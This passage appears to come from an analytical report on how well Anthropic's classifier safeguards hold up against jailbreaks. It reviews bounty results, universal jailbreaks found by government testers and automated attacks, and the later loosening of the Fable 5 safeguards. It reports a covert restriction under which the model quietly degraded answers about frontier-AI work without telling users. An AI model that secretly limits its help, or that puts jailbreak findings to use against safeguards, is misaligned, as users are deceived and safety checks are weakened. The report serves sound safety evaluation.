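Changes in hardware or serving software can alter activations even when the model stays the same. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor, the activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% in relative terms. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines the problem more broadly, with 5,568 comparisons between numerical precisions and batch sizes. A routine hardware change seems much less risky than a new model, at least for ordinary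 prompts, but it is still easy enough to check.

Anthropic avoids the frozen-probe problem by fitting a separate probe to each protected model. Its research probe used Sonnet 4's activations, and its production probe used Sonnet 4.5's. But a refitted probe is a new classifier with its own errors, and in the production system it affects both which exchanges reach the second stage and how the system scores them. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and found that results could vary substantially even within a single design.

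### More capable models

A more capable protected model gives better answers to the requests a classifier misses, and it may also lose less of its ability under attack. Many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, as the two attacks on Opus 4 did, and this "jailbreak tax" gives a safeguard some extra protection.

That protection seems to be weakening. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five biology benchmarks. More capable models lost less performance when jailbroken, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Losses persisted on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, and appeared substantial in a preliminary test of agents. The paper advises developers not to rely on performance loss in a safety case without testing the specific model,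 jailbreak and task.

The chain-of-steps model shows how much this could matter. As an invented example, suppose an attack gets past the classifier every time, and the distorted answers give a person a 70% chance of completing each step with an old model and a 90% chance with a new one. The chance of completing ten steps rises from about 3% to 35%, even though the classifier's miss rate is the same in both cases.

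Anthropic's pass mark is half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so scores may not fully reflect this change. If a newer, better model writes the comparison answers, half the detail may be more dangerous than before, and two systems with equal scores may not be equally safe.

### Is it mainly the classifier that matters?

In the 2026 comparison, the two-classifier system guarded Sonnet 3.7 and the single classifier guarded Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues write in a footnote that they don't believe this difference affects the comparison much, because the earlier paper shows that the system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier's.

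The earlier paper's evidence is its test on a tenth of the bounty prompts, where classifiers helped far more than safety training did. But the test didn't vary the model's capability, which is the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 that should most worry a safeguard's developer. The attackers had also written the prompts for a system with classifiers, which may have affected how well safety training did on its own.

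There is still a reasonable argument for the assumption. An input classifier gives a request the same score whichever model it protects, so a request it blocks stays blocked. The argument is weaker for classifiers that read answers, since a different model writes different answers. If damaged answers helped Sharma and colleagues' output classifiers spot unfamiliar attacks, a more capable model that wrote cleaner answers would make those attacks harder to recognise. For a system with a probe, the assumption can't be right as it stands, because the protected model is part of the classifier.

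The difference in protected models could have biased the comparison either way. If Opus 4 was easier to exploit because it handled disguised requests better, the single classifier is better than it looked. But Opus 4's safety training would explain some of the result if it was stronger.

A direct test of the assumption would pair each of two classifiers with each of two protected models, then have a comparable group of new attackers try to break each of the four systems, using the same questions and grading. If the assumption is right, swapping the classifier should change the results a lot and swapping the model should change them little. The test should also measure the quality of the answers that get through. Replaying stored attacks on all four systems would take less work and could be done first, although attacks written for an older model may not exploit all of a newer model's capabilities.

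Counting only serious breaks would make this test impractically large. The developer would need about 70 breaks in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that one protected model is broken at twice the rate of the other, given equal effort on both. Attackers find only a handful of breaks in good safeguards. Recording how long each attacker takes to get a first, second and third useful answer would provide far more data from the same number of people.

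## What fresh attacks on the later versions found

Anthropic first let the public attack a looser version in a week-long demonstration in February 2025. The system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's 2026 summary treats it as the same chemical-weapons successor that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions and could see whether each answer passed an automated grader. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the demonstration.

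Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. A second participant's jailbreak was borderline because it required feeding in parts of the last answer and making sizeable changes for some other questions. The other two also got through every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

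The prototype's clean record did not carry over to the first looser version that the public could attack, but it is less clear that this version was easier to break. People spent about 3,700 hours attacking it in the demonstration and about 4,720 hours attacking the prototype in the bounty. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a single break would have a 44% chance of falling in the demonstration. The chance that every break fell there would be 19% for two breaks and 4% for four. The results are therefore almost no evidence that the looser version was weaker if only the clear universal jailbreak counts, and fairly strong evidence if all four results count. Counting one or two is fairer, because the bounty had asked for one strategy that answered everything.

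Counting people gives a similar answer. Anthropic's figure of 339 participants covers those who got past the first question. Four of those 339 is 1.2%, below the 1.6% that the bounty could not rule out for the prototype.

Other differences in conditions made the demonstration easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants had fewer questions, all on one subject, and got quicker feedback. But the pass mark was above half of an unguarded model's average score on seven of the eight questions, and on one it was 91% of that average. The grader also mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, although Anthropic estimates that only 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second try.

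### How long the successful attackers took

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four successful participants needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. The average active tester in the prototype's bounty spent about 26 hours, less than the fastest of these four. Some bounty testers must have worked much longer than the average, but the prototype may have survived partly because too few did.

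The demonstration's average was even lower, at about 11 hours per participant. The successful participants had worked more than four times as long as the typical one, a difference hidden by the total of 3,700 hours.

Even a nearly universal jailbreak needed a lot of adjustment for each new question, which helps the defender. Participants who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A criminal would have to make those adjustments without a grader.

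### The evidence at the launch of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The safeguards report relies on the earlier human tests but warns that there is "no guarantee that the deployed system achieves the same level of robustness". Robustness could be lower, according to the report, because the production classifiers were smaller than the ones people had attacked and had a lower target false-positive rate.

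Anthropic's published evidence on the release candidate, the version it intended to ship, came mostly from automated tests. In a replay of attacks from the earlier bounty, the previous system blocked 93.1% and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, so the release candidate missed about a quarter as many. This replay has the bias described earlier, because people had fitted the attacks to an older system. The release candidate also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 synthetic attacks on 25 biology questions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers in that test. A more capable model such as Opus 4 might have handled the disguised questions better.

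Other tests measured whether the classifiers covered the right subjects. The classifiers blocked all the material from an internal trial of attack planning, 72.3% of a virology test and 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Anthropic did not expect them to block everything in the virology test or WMDP, because the question writers had left out the most dangerous material.

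Bug bounty participants and other red teamers also attacked the release candidate and found several methods that extracted information the classifiers should have blocked. Most of the answers they got were much worse than an unguarded model's, and Anthropic says it had effective fixes. But the report gives no hours or query counts for this work, so readers can't compare it with the 33 hours from the demonstration.

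Anthropic also measured how well it could repair a classifier after someone broke it. It took about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's testers, split them by date, and trained on variations of the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it took another hour or two, and deploying it sometimes took days. False positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The improvement is probably smaller against new attackers, because many of the same people must have written prompts in both halves. Each repair also produces a retrained classifier that nobody has attacked yet.

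### How much a successful jailbreak was worth

Anthropic's safeguards report also argues that an attacker who gets past the classifiers still gets worse help. In a trial, 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems at the start. The unguarded group did significantly better than both.

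Eight people per group is too few to show that the jailbreak was useless, but the gap between using it and using an unguarded model was large enough to detect. Anthropic warns against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

The scores from the public demonstration support the argument less well. In total across the eight questions, passing answers earned 69% of the points that an unguarded model's answers earned, and on one question they earned slightly more. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the 69% reflects when they stopped as well as what their jailbreaks could do.

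Results from newer models weaken the argument further. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%.

### Four systems and 21 serious breaks

The most useful published comparison is by Cunningham and colleagues, who had people attack all four systems described earlier and counted high-risk vulnerabilities (more than five of eight questions answered at half detail). They divided the count by the number of queries because some systems faced more attacks than others.

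| System | Traffic refused | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| First cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

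The intervals are not in the paper. They follow from the counts if breaks occur independently of each other.

The two-classifier system has the same basic design as the prototype, but its classifiers are smaller and its refusal rate is hundreds of times lower. Four of its 13 vulnerabilities produced answers to all eight questions at half detail. Each of the four counts as a failure by the standard that the prototype had met for two months. The people who found them reported an average of 27 hours of work.

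The single classifier had one break of that kind, which took 100 hours. In the cascade's bounty, no jailbreak produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, according to a footnote, expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Nobody answered all eight questions on the production system. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

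### Is the production system really the most robust?

The production system's measured rate is a little over a quarter of the two-classifier system's, but one break is not much to go on. Suppose the two systems have the same true rate. The production system received 198,000 of their combined 893,000 queries, or 22%, so each of the 14 breaks had a 22% chance of landing on it. The chance that it would get no more than one of them is

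0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

A result this favourable would therefore occur about 15% of the time even if nothing had improved, so it is weak evidence of improvement. If testers had sent twice as many queries and found two breaks, the measured rate would be the same, but that probability would fall to about 5%.

The absence of a universal jailbreak against the production system is even weaker evidence. Four of the breaks against the two-classifier system got answers to every question. If the production system were just as vulnerable, there would still have been a 37% chance of finding no such break against it.

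The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Comparison | Breaks | Chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier and two classifiers | 2 and 13 | 25% |
| Production and two classifiers | 1 and 13 | 15% |
| Production and first cascade | 1 and 5 | 51% |
| All three later systems together and two classifiers | 8 and 13 | 4.5% |

The last row is the most persuasive. All three later systems judge the answer together with the request, and as a group they had fewer than half as many breaks per query as the two-classifier system, which judged requests and answers separately. Judging them together seems fairly likely to have helped. There is hardly any evidence that the production system is more robust than the cascade it replaced, though it costs about an eighth as much.

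These percentages probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. They treat the breaks as independent, but one skilled person may submit several, and participants may reuse each other's ideas. If a few people found most of the 13 breaks, much of the difference between systems could come from who happened to take part.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time. This is mostly because it was broken only once, and the fastest of 13 attackers will usually be quicker than a single attacker. Average times don't favour the production system, since its 30 hours is slightly less than the cascade's average of 33 hours and far less than the 100 hours that one attacker needed against the single classifier. They treat the rate per query as the main measure because the others depend more on how much testing each system received.

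### The rules changed as well

Anthropic revised the bounty before testing the cascade and kept the revised rules for the production system. Testers no longer spent credits on queries, so it was easier to send many. If they sent more queries without putting more thought into their attacks, the measured rate would fall even if the safeguard hadn't improved. Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. A tester with answers to six of the eight questions would have less reason to finish and submit the attack, even though it would count as a high-risk vulnerability.

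Other changes helped the attackers. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers, and gave testers practice questions with grading criteria. It also replaced four of the eight target questions, and it's hard to know whether the new ones were easier. In the prototype's bounty, attackers had succeeded on the easiest question more than seven times as often as on the hardest, so changing the questions could easily matter as much as changing the classifier.

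The query count also depends partly on the classifier. The researchers counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for ordinary work. A classifier that catches more attacks will put more users above that threshold, which adds their queries to the total and makes the rate look a little lower.

The two-classifier and single-classifier tests used the older rules, and the cascade and production tests used the newer ones. The fairest comparisons are within each pair, where gaps that large would have a 25% and a 51% probability of arising by chance. The comparison with a 4.5% probability mixes the two sets of rules. The protected model also changed, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5.

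### The strict prototype and the cheap production system

Cunningham and colleagues did not retest the 2024 prototype alongside their four systems, but estimates of attack hours exist for both the prototype and the production system. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/1,736, or about 1.7 universal jailbreaks per thousand hours. This is about 2.7 times as high as the prototype's bound of 0.64 per thousand hours.

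The bound is looser because the system has been tested less, which isn't evidence that it is weaker. After another 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, the two bounds would be equal.

Near misses provide a little more information. Nine reports on the prototype answered at least seven of ten questions at half detail, a rate of 1.9 per thousand hours. One attack on the production system answered at least six of eight, a rate of 0.6 per thousand hours. If the true rates were equal, the production system would do this well about 20% of the time. The two criteria don't match exactly, and lenient grading probably inflated the prototype's count. Still, these numbers are no evidence that the production system is easier for bounty hunters to break than the prototype.

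That is a considerable achievement, because the production system refuses nearly 900 times less ordinary traffic than the prototype did. For this system, robustness did not fall steadily as refusals and costs came down. The evidence for that is the 1,736 hours of attack on the production system itself, not the 4,720 hours on the prototype. Those 4,720 hours could also have been cited for the two-classifier system, which people broke repeatedly.

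### Attackers outside the bounties

Government testers have had more success than bug bounty participants. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic could not simply patch one of these, so it redesigned the safeguard's architecture to address the underlying weakness.

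These testers had documents on how the safeguards worked, access to unguarded models, the classifiers' scores, and at times daily contact with Anthropic's engineers. Few criminals would have any of these advantages. The results are still relevant to the transfer question because they show that more time and information could expose weaknesses in versions that looked strong in a bounty.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. On a set of harmful biology questions, the answers earned an average of 68% of the available marks with Anthropic's classifiers and 75.6% with OpenAI's. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a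 leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help.

This attack also shows a problem with counting breaks per query. It used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, more than three times as many as people sent to the production system in its bounty. One break in 660,000 queries is a rate of 0.0015 per thousand, lower than that of any of the four systems in Anthropic's comparison, so a system that an automated attack had completely defeated would look like the safest. The rate is useful for comparing people who work in similar ways, but it's misleading when some attackers use software that can send queries all day.

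Sending so many queries should get an attacker noticed. The institute used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and says that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after repeated flags. The deployed system's robustness therefore depends on account monitoring as well as the classifier. A bounty doesn't test that monitoring if its testers' accounts are protected from bans. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed defences aimed at the institute's attack.

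The classifier alone did badly in a later test. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that the same attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, depending on which of three Claude models it guarded. The attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2% at the model's highest reasoning setting. Anthropic's own researchers published these results four months after the company reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in the production system. The earlier finding was accurate for the bounty's participants, but it would have poorly predicted what a well-resourced attacker could do.

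### Harder to break, but still breakable

Results for other developers' systems are similar. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time its red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months for some models.

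Breaking safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for the subject it guards most heavily applies to other subjects.

Anthropic considers the main danger to be a universal jailbreak that anyone can find on the internet, and its record on these is better. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its upgraded classifiers since their launch in May 2025. More than 100 people a month had been attacking them through the bounty. The company's threat-intelligence contractors had found none in private forums either, though Anthropic admits they may not have gained access to the places where people would share one. Its bounty and outside red teams did find jailbreaks, which took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped.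 At launch, it had said it could often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days.

Attack tests also can't find places where the safeguard isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left its biology classifiers off in those chats for eleven months. A red team attacking the ordinary product, where the classifiers were on, could not have discovered this.

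## A strict launch loosened in use: Claude Fable 5

The 2024 prototype never reached customers. In June 2026 Anthropic released a deliberately over-restrictive system to the public, then loosened it in stages while people were using it.

Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 and differs only in its safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8,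 answered it.

The biology classifier was especially broad. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier, which would also have kept the model from people who never ask about biology.

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier production system, because a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges, each equally and independently likely to trigger a classifier, a 5% rate per session would equal about 0.26% per exchange. Rates also differ widely between users. A web designer might go weeks without a fallback, while a virologist might get one with nearly every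 question.

### Fallback instead of refusal

A refusal gives the user no answer, whereas a fallback gives them a weaker model's answer and a notice of the switch. Someone who asks about a blood test will often be satisfied with that answer, so a false positive is less of a problem for them. This is probably partly why Anthropic could sell a system with such strict classifiers.

Fallback also limits how much the safeguard can protect, because an attacker who never gets past the classifiers still gets whatever help the weaker model will give. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently across its tests of hacking ability, and concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

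The choice of fallback model is therefore part of the safeguard. Flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability, but it may still help an attacker more than Opus 4.8 did. Tests also need to include the fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) points out that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Breaking the fallback model gives an attacker less than breaking Fable itself, but it is still a break of the system customers use.

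Honest users can end up with a less capable model on work that needed the better one. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Security professionals complained soon after the June launch. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable had sent his routine work on incident response and detection to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI wrote that the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company had expected to block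 some benign requests but wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could.

The strongest backlash was against a restriction that users couldn't see. When people asked for help with building frontier AI models, Fable was designed to give weaker answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It soon apologised and made the restriction visible, while warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. A visible restriction is also easier for a developer to measure, because users can only report false positives they know about.

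### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's diagram of the safety margin arranges requests from clearly benign on the left, through ambiguous, to clearly harmful on the right. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary, which Anthropic places among the benign requests. The margin consists of the benign requests that the classifier blocks, those between the boundary and the start of the ambiguous requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

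In a more detailed account published after the model returned in July, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't easily find | Block |
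| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, security training | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The diagram also distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic considered all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be minor. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch and that Anthropic denied it.

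Whether a jailbreak is minor depends partly on the size of the margin. Suppose the classifier blocks every score above 1, harmful requests score at least 2.5, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 1. The jailbreak then lets through requests that would normally score up to 2, none of them harmful. If engineers raise the threshold to 2, the same jailbreak lets through requests that would normally score up to 3, including some harmful ones. It is no longer minor, so a developer who shrinks the margin needs to retest the jailbreaks it once dismissed.

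### What Anthropic had tested at launch

The launch post reports that an external bug bounty on the cyber safeguards produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red teams hadn't found one for long agentic tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them.

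By the rule of three, zero breaks in 1,000 hours gives an upper bound of about three universal jailbreaks per thousand hours. This is nearly five times the bound for the 2024 prototype, because the test was shorter. The bounty tested the cyber classifiers, so it is little help in judging the biology classifier that Anthropic later loosened.

### The first update made Fable stricter

Three days after launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

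Anthropic then found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic again reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Fable returned on 1 July.

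The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how the new classifier would do against others. When Fable returned, some users thought Anthropic had made the model itself worse. According to paddo, outside testers found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had lost nearly three weeks of sales over a bypass it considered minor, so it had a strong reason to keep a wide safety margin, but its customers were pressing for a narrower one.

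### Three ways to block less

A developer can reduce blocks by improving the classifier, shrinking the margin or narrowing the definition of what is forbidden. Announcements often report the combined effect as a single percentage, but each change affects protection differently.

| Change | Harmless requests blocked | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | Fewer | Can stay the same or improve |
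| Smaller margin | Fewer | Weaker, because more harmful requests score below the threshold |
| Narrower definition | Fewer | Weaker for the newly permitted uses |

Only a better classifier can leave both the rule and its protection intact, and even then retraining can introduce new mistakes.

A narrower definition can be the right choice if the old one forbade things that did little harm. But it changes what the test counts as well as what the system blocks. Suppose a classifier blocks 99 of 100 requests on a forbidden list, and the company then permits 40 of them. If the classifier blocks 59 of the remaining 60, its detection rate is still about 98%, yet users can now get answers to 40 more requests. Whether this makes the system less safe depends on how dangerous those 40 were, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

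OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse is a useful comparison, although OpenAI didn't launch it as over-restrictive and then relax it. OpenAI estimated both how many fewer images were flagged and how many abusive images were found, and the definition of abuse hadn't changed. Showing that a classifier has improved requires this sort of evidence, because a fall in blocks alone could come from any of the three changes.

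The number of fallbacks on Fable can drop even if the safeguard doesn't change, because the people who triggered the most fallbacks may move to Mythos or stop asking Fable about their work. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards, through Anthropic's verification programmes.

### August: far fewer biology fallbacks

On 7 August Anthropic updated the biology classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

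Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It attributes the improvement to the classifier getting better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. But its diagram of the update also shows the boundary moving to the right, which means a smaller margin. The update therefore seems to combine two of the three changes, and we can't tell from the 85% how much each contributed.

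The figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through. Suppose the launch classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests, 100 of them dual use or harmful. After an 85% reduction, it diverts 150. These could be all 100 risky requests plus 50 harmless ones, or 80 risky and 70 harmless. Users would notice hardly any difference, but in the second case Fable would answer 20 risky requests that it used to pass to a weaker model.

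Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. This sounds like a test of whether the classifier recognises forbidden subjects. Such a test is necessary, but it differs from testing the classifier against people who try to disguise those subjects. The announcement contains no attack success rate, red-teaming hours or statement about universal jailbreaks.

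The loss of protection may still have been small. The launch classifier was so broad that much of what it blocked had little to do with weapons, and loosening a very strict threshold usually reduces detection only slightly at first. Someone who asks about a dangerous pathogen in plain words will probably still get Opus 5. The greater worry is someone who disguises a dangerous project as ordinary research or health care, because the update loosened restrictions on some of the subjects that make a good disguise. Anthropic gave this kind of disguise as a reason for the strict launch.

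When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 three weeks later, it wrote that the model had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. By then Fable 5 had used two very different biology classifiers, one from June and one from August. Anthropic presumably meant the August one, in which case attacks on the June classifier would be poor evidence about Fable 5.1.

### September: some cyber requests become legitimate

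In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic presented the new release as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. The cyber safeguards had 60% fewer false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard'*. Anthropic told customers this was partly because they could now use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them.

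So part of the 60% came from changing the rules. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the version of a program that its developers write. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version.

There is a good argument for the change. Software maintainers need to find flaws before they can fix them, and Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers from finding and responsibly disclosing them. Blocking Fable also provides little protection when other models can find the same flaws. But Anthropic's rule against "high-uplift" vulnerability finding covers only what other widely available models can't do, so it forbids less whenever competitors release better models, even if Fable and its classifiers stay the same.

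It also makes comparison with June harder. If the flaws in the Amazon report were in source code, Fable 5.1's rules would permit most of what the researchers obtained. A red team repeating their work in September could get the same answers and correctly report that the safeguard had not been bypassed.

Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking. Without safeguards, it wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of trials on a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. A wider margin alone would have produced more false positives, so the narrower definition and any improvement in the classifier must have more than offset it. In tests on purely defensive coding, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. This is evidence of real improvement, because those requests were never supposed to be forbidden.

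Anthropic published much more about robustness this time than in the August announcement. It used an automated attacker and hired outside testers.

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls per attempt, eight runs per model | Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
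| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that could be turned into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacks on 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits, and useful answers to two questions |

Anthropic's automated attacker gets feedback when a request is blocked and can go back to try something else, so this is a better test than replaying old attacks. Anthropic also ran it from scratch on Fable 5, which makes the comparison fairer. However, Anthropic had used attacks from its own automated red teamers to train the classifiers, which may have given the classifiers an advantage in this test.

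The evidence from human testers is more limited. They found no universal jailbreaks in 74 hours, which gives an upper bound of about 41 per thousand hours, more than sixty times the prototype's bound. Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was plainly permitted and that the other ten used Fable only for requests its policy allows. In four of those ten, the testers eventually obtained a working exploit with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve similar results without Fable. This is plausible, but testing them on the same tasks would have settled the question.

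Anthropic's main claim about jailbreaks also changed. In June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September it said that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, and that this was still true of Fable 5. Its new severity scale adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal and easy to find and use. The September claim could therefore be true even if experts had developed a universal jailbreak over several months, because that jailbreak might not score as critical.

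The September claim doesn't show whether the June claim still holds. The new wording doesn't mean that someone had found a universal jailbreak, and a severity scale is more informative than a yes-or-no answer when jailbreaks differ so much in what they can do. For Fable 5.1, the closest equivalent to the June claim is the result from Trajectory Labs, which is based on less than a tenth as many hours as the launch bounty.

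### November: another large reduction

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If all the blocks were in these two subjects, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks to produce the 55% overall drop.

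Together, the biology reductions are a large change from the launch. If Fable 5.1 used the August classifier and people asked similar questions throughout, of every 100 biology requests that the June classifier diverted, 15 would still fall back after August and about nine after November. The two 60% reductions in cybersecurity can't be combined this way, because the September figure is for false positives and the November figure is for all blocks.

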